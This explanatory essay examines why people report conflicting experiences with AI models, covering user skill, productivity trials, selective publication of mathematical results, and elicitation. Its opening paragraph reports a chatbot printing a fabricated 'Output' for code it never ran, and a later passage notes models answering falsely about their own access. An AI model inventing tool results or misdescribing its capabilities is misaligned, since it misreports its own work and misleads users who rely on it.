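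The chatbot's replies could hide the problem. When one user asked for an exponential, it wrote a short program and then printed "Output: 2.117..." without running anything. The number happened to be correct, so the user had no reason to suspect this. Another user linked to a well-known Titanic passenger dataset. The dataset was probably in the model's training data, so the model could write suitable code without opening the link. That success would encourage the user to link to private data next time, and the result would probably be much worse.

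The count of 50 is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues inferred what users believed from what they typed, but some users may just have been testing the chatbot, and a request to remove all errors might be a way of asking for careful work. Researchers who joined later to check the labels agreed with them only modestly. The study doesn't measure how often the chatbot corrected the user, or how often such requests led to bad answers.

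Many current products can search the web, read files and run code, so most of these requests would now be reasonable in the right product. But this makes conflicting reports more likely in one respect, because the same request can work in one product and fail in another that looks just like it. For instance, paying subscribers at first had to switch on OpenAI's Python tool for GPT-4. Two people could therefore have asked "GPT-4" to analyse the same data when only one had a model that could do the calculations.

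### One question, several problems

Suppose four managers each ask a model which of their company's branches lost money in March. They use the same words and have the same accounts, but send them differently:

| What the manager sends | What reaches the model | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted table | The figures, as text | Compare the figures |
| A scanned page | A picture, or text that software extracted from it | Read the figures correctly, then compare them |
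| A link, in a product with web access | Whatever the product can open at that address | Find the right table, then compare the figures |
| A link, in a product without web access | Only the address | Ask for the figures, since any answer would be a guess |

All four could later write that they had asked the model a simple question about their accounts. A wrong answer to the manager who pasted the table is evidence about the model's reasoning, but a wrong answer to the manager with the scan may come from correct reasoning about a misread figure. The manager whose link never opened has learned mainly about the product, and about whether the model flags missing input.

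A screenshot of the conversation may show a file's name but not what the software extracted from the file. Asking the model what it can access is also unreliable, since models sometimes give false answers about themselves. A better test is to ask for a particular figure from the middle of the document and compare the answer with the original.

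## How users differ in skill and standards, and misjudge their own gains

Two people can give the same system the same task and the same file and still report opposite results because they differ in how they ask, what they count as a good answer, or how well they can tell what they gained. A programmer who calls a model useless, for example, may have asked badly, may have asked well but rejected work that a colleague would accept, or may have saved an hour without noticing.

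### Skilled users run into more failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that people who are good at using AI have more bad experiences with it than less skilled users do. They studied about 27,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025, drawn from WildChat, a service that gave anonymous users free access in exchange for permission to publish their chats.

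A language model rated the user's skill in each conversation, from minimal to high, based on good habits, such as refining a request over several turns, and bad ones, such as accepting answers uncritically. Other models then looked for failures and judged whether they were visible. A failure is visible if something in the conversation reveals it, such as an objection from the user. It is invisible if the conversation seems to end well even though the answer missed what the user needed. The user may have believed a false claim that was stated confidently, or received a competent answer to a slightly different question.

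Potts and Sudhof excluded two large batches of unusual conversations, one built on a viral recipe for image prompts and the other apparently from a bot in a game's chat group. The first two rows below describe the remaining 20,969 conversations, and multiplying figures from those rows gives the last two.

| | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
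| Share of those failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 21% | 14% |
| Conversations with an at least partly visible failure | 3% | 50% |

The most skilled users had a visible failure in half of their conversations, compared with about one in thirty for the least skilled. Much of this difference is explained by the harder tasks that skilled users attempted, which averaged 3.1 on a 5-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. In a statistical model that controlled for task complexity and conversation length, greater skill was associated with more success. Skilled users were also more likely to rescue part of the result after something went wrong.

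### Why complaints don't track competence

Suppose two tenants each ask a model to summarise a lease, and both summaries leave out the clause on ending it early. One tenant accepts the summary without checking it. The other compares it with the lease, points out the omission, and gets a corrected version. The first tenant will probably tell friends that AI is great with legal documents. The second will probably tell them that it missed the most important clause, despite having used the model better.

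So a complaint about AI is poor evidence that the user did something wrong, although people often reply that they did. A satisfied report is also weaker evidence than it looks, especially from someone who couldn't check the answer. If users complained whenever a failure was visible, the most skilled users in this study would have complained roughly fourteen times as often per conversation as the least skilled, even though invisible failures were more common among the least skilled.

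That ratio is probably too high, because the study's measures of skill and visibility overlap. Pushing back counts as a sign of skill, and it also makes a failure visible. Failures may also make users look skilled, since someone who gets a good answer at once has no reason to refine the request. The ratings apply to single conversations, so the same person could count as skilled in one and unskilled in another.

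Users also notice some invisible failures. Potts and Sudhof count "walkaways" as invisible failures, in which the user stops replying without having got what they needed. Some of those users surely knew the answer was bad, and they may have complained about it elsewhere.

The models in these conversations ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, so the failure rates are out of date. Language models also assigned all the labels. The pattern seems likely to outlast the numbers, because even with better models, people who check answers will find more mistakes and people who trust a tool will give it harder work.

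Potts and Sudhof didn't measure knowledge of the subject, which is different from skill with AI. A tax lawyer who has never used a chatbot may write clumsy prompts but spot a wrong answer immediately. People who know the subject well can also have less to gain from AI. In an experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 helped those who started below average the most.

### The same answer under different standards

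People also disagree about what makes an answer good. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, about "vibe-testing", or judging a model informally by trying it on one's own prompts. Most (82%) had done this. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with their way of working (41%). Most (86%) had also come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

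The researchers then simulated such tests with 200 short programming problems, 100 from each of two benchmarks, and four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Each problem came in its original form, in neutral rewordings, and in versions rewritten to include what that user would want. Language models compared two systems' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, that answer won. Otherwise, the judges weighed qualities such as clarity and tone by their importance to that user.

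One comparison was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won on one of the two benchmarks:

| Simulated user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

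The first column shows the effect of standards, because the prompts are the same for all four users. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons by the beginner's standards and 91% by the advanced developer's. Itzhak and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give brief solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like ones. A beginner and a professional who tried the same problem could therefore recommend different models, and each would be right about which one suited them.

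In the beginner's row, the user's standards stay the same, but GPT-5.1's share of wins rises from 3% to 77% when the prompt includes what a beginner wants. Neutral rewording raises it only to 6%, so the change comes from the added information. A beginner who finds GPT-5.1 too terse may only need to ask for an explanation.

These results depend heavily on the models. GPT-5.1's lead with the advanced developer shrank from 91% to 58% after rewriting. Between two Qwen3 models, the larger won 54% of the beginner's comparisons both before and after rewriting.

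No real beginners took part, and the automatic judges agreed with one another only moderately. Six graduate students agreed with the judges 89% of the time, but on only 32 comparisons, which the researchers chose partly because they were short and partly because the judges already agreed on them. None of the 32 involved GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewritten prompts and served as one of the judges, which might have favoured it, although the pattern was mostly similar when another model did the rewriting. The experiment shows convincingly that standards and requests can reverse a preference, but it doesn't measure how often this happens among real users.

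Standards matter just as much for whether work is acceptable at all. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, counts a change to a program as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) that the programs' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes by recent AI agents. Someone who runs the tests could therefore report success on code that a maintainer would call a failure.

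Judgments of the newest models also depend on the user's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and Astra, the two that lead the group's own index of AI capabilities. A person who needs a rough draft could be delighted with the same output.

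### Slower while feeling faster

People can also misjudge what they gained by their own standards. The best-known evidence is a trial from early 2025, which is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on the projects used in the trial.

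The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then assigned randomly, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

They forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

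The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers' mistake is much clearer, because they estimated a 20% saving and even the low end of that range is a slowdown.

They made this mistake even though they had recorded their own working times. A programmer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Comparing average times with and without AI doesn't easily solve this, because some tasks are much harder than others. The researchers could make a fair comparison only by assigning tasks at random and adjusting for their expected difficulty.

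Becker and colleagues warned that these results don't show that AI slows programmers down in general. The participants worked on projects they already knew extremely well, which averaged over a million lines of code and had very strict standards. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before.

### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR, the evaluator that ran the trial, started a larger one in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026. A negative number in this table means that tasks took less time when AI was allowed:

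| Group | Programmers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The original group's estimate moved by 37 percentage points in the follow-up, from slower to faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August 2026, says it was essentially unchanged.

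Both new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

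For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, seven of them still take two hours each but the other three take only half an hour each, so the whole list takes 15.5 hours instead of 20. If the programmer submits only the first seven to the trial, because the others would be too tedious without AI, the trial will show no gain.

The first trial may have had some of the same bias. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

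Timing the work had also become harder, because some people ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, and were unsure how many hours to record for each task. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even with perfect records, "how much faster does AI make you?" has more than one correct answer, because people change what they do once they have AI. In May 2026 METR gave the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. If AI then halves the time per code change and the engineer still splits the day equally, the engineer makes eight code changes a day instead of four and still finishes four documents.

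- **Measured on the old tasks**, the gain is 1.33x, because the original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight.
- **Measured on the new tasks**, the gain is 1.5x, because the new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand.
- **Measured by value**, the gain is somewhere in between and depends on how useful the extra code changes are.

In one METR example, the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes). If code changes double from 4 to 8 while documents stay at 4, the value rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

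The three measures diverge quickly as AI improves. If a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the gain is 1.67x on the old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on the new tasks. The engineer could truthfully tell one friend that AI makes work three times as fast and another that it saves 40% of the time on the old workload.

The value gain falls between the other two only if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI really helps with each task. The 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt that they know how much it helps.

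A large speed gain can also come from work of little value. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and someone does it only because AI has made it quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. Measured on the new tasks, the speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if nobody needed the website.

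### What technical workers say they gain

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 programmers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made their work 3x as fast. METR asked three questions about value, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

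METR designed two of the value questions so that the answer to one should be roughly 1 divided by the answer to the other, but people's answers differed noticeably from that. The sample was also far from random, since many respondents came from METR's own contacts and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a value gain of 10x or more on at least two of the questions:

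- Two had public work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.
- Two described results that seemed doubtful given what METR believed AI agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was more a gain in speed or quantity than in value.
- Two gave too little information to judge.

METR checked only seven people, whom it had picked for their extreme answers, so the results can't show how common exaggeration is. In most cases, METR also relied on its own impressions. But it found no clear example of someone whose work had become ten times as valuable.

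METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, but they may have corrected too much, or their work may benefit less from AI.

Respondents also estimated that their value gain in March 2025 had been 1.3x. The programmers in the first trial had believed they gained about as much (a 20% saving in time is a gain of 1.25x), but METR measured their times and found that they had been slower. Other people may really have gained that much in 2025. Errors like the programmers' are one reason METR gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models.

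The survey's 3x speedup would mean needing 67% less time, whereas even the returning programmers in the second trial needed only 18% less. One likely reason for the gap is that the trial timed tasks that people were willing to do without AI, while the survey probably counted many that respondents would never have attempted by hand. The survey also came several months later, when the tools had improved. Respondents presumably overestimated their gains too, though nobody knows by how much.

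### Checking the claims against the work

Output can also be a misleading check, since AI makes some kinds of output very easy to produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8x as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a March 2026 survey, the median staff member estimated a 4x gain in their own output.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how much the eightfold increase in code raises the value of a researcher's work. The simplest version assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. In a standard economic model, value then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

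The estimate would be lower if AI writes longer code to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the gain falls to roughly 2x. But AI surely helps with some non-coding work, which would raise the estimate. Kwa presents this as a personal view that others at METR dispute, so it doesn't prove that the staff's 4x was too high.

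Gains for one person can also create work for another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output didn't rise to match. After AI agents arrived, reviewing code took longer, and reviewers sent more of it back for changes. A programmer who says AI has sped everything up and a reviewer on the same team who says it has slowed everything down may both be describing their own work accurately.

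Records of individual work also show large differences between people. METR examined seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that the tool made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain, because they exclude work done without Claude Code and include tasks the staff might not otherwise have attempted.

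Gains are hard to judge even with access to a company's confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research across the company. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what it showed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusions.

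METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the end of that month, describes a pilot that avoids the main problem with the earlier trials. All participants used AI, which removed the reason to stay away, and they all did the same task, so they couldn't hold any back. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

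That figure compares two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Ordinary users can make a similar comparison by timing an old and a new model on the same job. They may well be right that the new model is faster but badly wrong about how long the job would have taken by hand.

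## Which experiences get reported

People publish successes and failures at different rates. This selective reporting makes the published cases misstate how often a model succeeds, even when each user has judged the result correctly.

Suppose 100 accountants each ask a model to find the mistake in a set of books, and it succeeds for ten of them. If all ten write about it but only five of the other 90 do, two-thirds of the posts will describe a success, although the model failed nine times in ten. Checking the posts for accuracy wouldn't correct the impression that the model usually succeeds, because every post is true. Readers don't know how many attempts the reported cases came from.

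### How posting rates change the picture

Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that people post, and b the share of failures that people post. Out of N attempts, people post saN successes and (1 − s)bN failures. N cancels, so the share of posts that describe a success is

sa ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b)

Now suppose people make 10,000 attempts with a model that succeeds 5% of the time, which gives 500 successes and 9,500 failures. What the public sees depends on the posting rates:

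| Successes posted | Failures posted | Success posts | Failure posts | Share of posts showing success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| 1% | 1% | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 475 | 1% |

If the first row describes a forum of enthusiasts and the last a forum of sceptics, the enthusiasts will think the model works about half the time, and the sceptics will think it almost never works. Both groups can support their view with true stories about the same model.

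Only the ratio of the two posting rates matters. Dividing success posts by failure posts gives

(s ÷ (1 − s)) × (a ÷ b)

The enthusiasts post successes 20 times as readily as failures, so a true ratio of 1 success to 19 failures becomes 20 to 19 in their posts. Sharing successes more than failures skews what readers see in the same way. If people post successes five times as readily as failures, and each posted success reaches four times as many readers as each posted failure, successes are again overrepresented by a factor of 20.

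Readers can't infer a model's true success rate from posts unless they know how likely people are to post successes compared with failures. When half the posts describe successes, the true rate is 50% if people are equally likely to post either result, about 5% if they are 20 times as likely to post a success, and about 83% if they are five times as likely to post a failure.

The number of success stories is an even poorer guide to a model's capability than their share. If ten times as many people try the same model, the enthusiasts' forum will have 1,000 success stories instead of 100, even though the model hasn't improved.

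Posting rates probably also depend on the task, because people like to post surprises. They post when a model solves a research problem or fails to count coffee mugs, but hardly anyone posts that a model counted the mugs correctly. Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 easy questions correctly, and people post 20% of its failures and 0.1% of its successes. They will publish 100 failures and about ten successes. Someone who also reads the enthusiasts' posts about hard problems will conclude that the model solves half of all hard problems and fails nine in ten easy ones. Tests with fixed questions show that models are uneven, but posts can make them look far more uneven than they are.

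### OpenAI's mathematics results

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten new results and put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If so, the success rate was about 2%, and if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, finding the ten results cost about fifty times the stated amount.

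OpenAI disclosed much more with its next large release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. It had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, 6% of those tried.

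OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 needed repairs, so errors affected only 17 manuscripts in total. The roughly 3,600 problems without a published result matter far more for judging the model's capabilities, and checking the manuscripts would not reveal them.

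Readers of the published results will rightly be astonished. One manuscript proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out exceptions in about a quarter of the region where they might have been. TechSpot quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes being stunned to find one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

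A mathematician who cares about one particular problem will probably get nowhere with the model if that problem is typical of the 4,000. If ten mathematicians in a department each submitted one such problem, there would be a 38% chance that none of them got anything. They could then truthfully report that they had tried the model on ten research problems and it had failed at all of them.

The department would still be wrong to call the model useless. A 9% chance of progress on a problem that may have occupied people for decades is very useful, especially when the average published result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If every failed attempt also took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each problem on which it had something to publish, which is still very little.

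A mathematician also can't assume that an obscure problem would be easier for the model. Leech and colleagues found that the apparent proofs covered 90 problems on an AI-compiled list of the top 500 open problems. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model's success rate on them was 18%, twice its overall rate.

The choice of problems affects any success rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A company that publishes how many problems it attempted can no longer hide its failures, but it still chooses which problems to attempt.

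### The Erdős problems

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. People often try out AI on these questions because they are short, public and easy to paste into a chatbot.

The mathematician Terence Tao has warned repeatedly that reports of AI attempts at math problems favor successes. He wrote that people and companies have little incentive to disclose that their AI made no progress on a problem, and that a post about a failure is less likely to go viral than one about a success. He praised a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that helps correct this by recording failed attempts as well as successful ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, which describes the database, puts the success rate at 1–2%.

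Some of the successes also sounded more impressive than they were. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's point that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Several times, an AI "solved" a problem whose solution somebody had already published. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" status, mostly by searching the literature.

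That criticism is now partly out of date. Bloom himself regards the solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, as a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful research. But the number of attempts behind such successes still goes unreported. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint from a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", and set out to run a test that fixes this.

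Bloom picked the open problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and no human help, for 340 attempts in all. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models, two older ones from OpenAI and two versions of Claude Fable, resolved none.

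The researchers gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it resolved three more conjectures. One dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

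Astra settled Erdős's first serious problem in two of four attempts, and the cheaper success cost $405. Someone could truthfully post that an AI had settled the problem for about $400. But Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all their attempts to resolve five conjectures, or about $44,000 per conjecture. They couldn't know in advance which attempts would succeed, so $44,000 is a better guide to what the next such result would cost.

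The average success rate is also a poor guide to any one problem. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others.

A different test, First Proof, used ten questions that mathematicians had encountered in their own research and had solved but not yet published. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI shared its model's attempts at all ten and judged that at least five were probably right.

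| Release or test | Problems tried | Resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026, any progress | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| An earlier proof-writing agent, cited by Adamczewski and Bloom | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
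| OpenAI, First Proof | 10 | at least 5 | at least 50% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the problems differ enormously in difficulty. The 68 conjectures were among the hardest that Bloom could find, and Astra might have solved more of them if it hadn't had to write the proofs in Lean. The First Proof questions all had short proofs. But in every row, the model succeeds and fails often enough to give both enthusiasts and sceptics plenty of true stories.

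Most public reports have no table like this, because the attempts are spread over many people. Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, and got a solution. If 1,000 amateurs each paste in one problem and the model solves 1% of them, ten people will be able to say that they tried once and it worked. A reader who sees only those ten stories will greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds, even though each person reported every attempt they made.

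### Who has reasons to publish what

Tao told Wong, in *The Edge of Mathematics*, that one big crowd really wants AI success stories, and that an "equal and opposite crowd" wants to dismiss all progress. The motives are more mixed than that, since most groups have some reason to publish each kind of result:

| Who | Reasons to publish successes | Reasons to publish failures |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Customers, recruits and investment | Credibility with researchers; making a rival look bad |
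| Investors | Their shares gain value if others are impressed | A stake in a competitor, or a bet that the price will fall |
| Sceptics | To show that an apparent success had human help or an old source | To support what they have already said in public |
| People seeking an audience | Amazing results attract readers | Absurd mistakes do too |
| People whose work is threatened | To warn colleagues and ask for protection | To show that employers still need them |

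Developers have the strongest motive to publicise successes, but they are also the group most able to publish the number of attempts, because they know how many they made. OpenAI published its number in October after consulting AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which had collected more than 600 replies from the mathematical community on how AI companies should release mathematical results. OpenAI didn't take all of the group's advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

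Mathematicians' work is threatened, for example, but their reports don't follow their interests in any simple way. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release and complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied that the association's members speak only for themselves. Neither the association in its complaint nor the advisory group in its request disputed what the model can do.

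Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, calls AI-generated proofs an existential crisis for mathematics and fears that they will leave no room for young mathematicians. Yet Goldberg also calls the power of AI in mathematics undeniable and reports that current models can solve some difficult problems from a single prompt, though not every problem. Goldberg did not believe this until seeing it in July 2026. The report is more convincing because Goldberg would apparently have preferred a different result.

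Some successes go unreported because the people who had them benefit from silence. A company that has found a profitable use for a model has good reason not to tell its competitors, and an employee who uses one to finish a day's work by lunchtime may not want the manager to know. Students who hand in essays written by a model also keep quiet about it. In these groups, failures could be more visible than successes even if nobody dislikes AI.

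A motive is a reason to expect that a and b differ, and a hint about which is larger, but it doesn't make a report false.

### Measuring the posting rates

The studies of Erdős problems measure s, the success rate. Measuring a and b is harder because it requires matching people's attempts, including those they never mentioned, with what they later posted. Companies have records of the attempts but often can't tell which ones succeeded, or which customer wrote an anonymous post. Researchers could instead ask a random sample of users what they had tried and what they had posted, though people may forget routine results sooner than surprising ones.

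Posting rates are known only where one organisation made all the attempts and accounted for them. In First Proof, OpenAI published all ten attempts, so a and b were both 1 and the published cases showed the true success rate. In October it published manuscripts only for problems on which the model had made progress, so b was 0. The formula then gives 100% for any value of s, so the manuscripts alone would have looked the same whether OpenAI had tried 400 problems or 400,000.

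For everyone else, a researcher could estimate the ratio by measuring both the true success rate and the share of posts that describe successes. For example, if AI solves 2% of the Erdős problems people try, and half of the posts about such attempts report a solution, then a success is 49 times as likely to be posted as a failure. The 2% is close to the rate in the database that Tao praised, but the half is invented, so the example only illustrates the method.

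Even a complete record of attempts can mislead if people choose in advance which tasks to include, as happened when programmers withheld tasks from METR's trial.

### Whether selection can produce a verified success

One objection is that none of this matters once somebody has checked the result. A correct proof is correct however many other attempts failed, and selection can't produce one from a model that is unable to prove theorems. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results in OpenAI's release had a complete proof in Lean by 10 October, and 3,600 failures don't make any of those proofs less valid.

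A checked proof shows that a model can solve a problem, regardless of how many other attempts failed. But anyone deciding whether to pay for an attempt needs the success rate, which can't be calculated from even a thousand verified successes without the total number of attempts.

The objection also depends on how well people check their results. The Sociable reports that when the First Proof team tried existing systems on its ten problems, the systems confidently produced a proof of every one, but only two of the proofs survived expert review. If ten amateurs had each posted one of those proofs as a success, eight of the posts would have been wrong. People may stay quiet about failures they recognize, but they will still post the failures they mistake for successes, alongside the real ones.

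Checking that an answer is correct doesn't always rule out luck. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether a share price will rise or fall on each of ten days, and the chatbot does no better than a coin toss. The chance of ten correct answers is 1 in 1,024, so about ten people will have a perfect record. Each can publish dated predictions that anyone can verify, so selective reporting can make a model with no forecasting ability look impressive. This problem doesn't arise with a long proof, because the chance of guessing hundreds of correct steps is practically zero.

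A correct proof may have come from an old paper or a mathematician's hints. Lean checks the logic but can't show where the idea came from. Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with this by using open problems and letting the models work alone.

A reported failure can be real even when reporting is selective. If a model did miscount some mugs, a screenshot is sound evidence of that mistake, however many correct counts went unposted.

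## Finding out what a model can do: elicitation

A screenshot of a wrong answer shows what a model did once. Someone who gives the same model better tools or more time may get the right answer. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, and the elicitation gap is the difference between its observed performance and its best feasible performance.

More elicitation can greatly raise a model's measured score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites an estimate that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. That 29-point gap is a minimum, because nobody knows whether another team could have reached 70%.

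The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs elicitation experiments in all its main areas of work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says the gains from elicitation can be comparable to those from training with five to twenty times as much computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that unless a claim about a model's capabilities specifies the elicitation used, it is only a claim about a test configuration.

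### Instructions, examples and tools

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest method, but it now seems to achieve little on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperature settings, but its scores varied about as much when neither changed. Epoch AI adds that prompts can matter a lot more when a model has to work through many steps with tools.

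Adding a few worked examples to the prompt takes only slightly more effort. The examples show the model what a good answer looks like, which can help if the instructions leave that unclear. Few measurements show gains from this on recent frontier models.

Tools and a suitable harness take more work to set up but can help much more. Starace ran five models through three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. In the simplest harness, the model alternated between thinking and acting. In the other two, it wrote a plan first, and in one of those it also rated its own progress.

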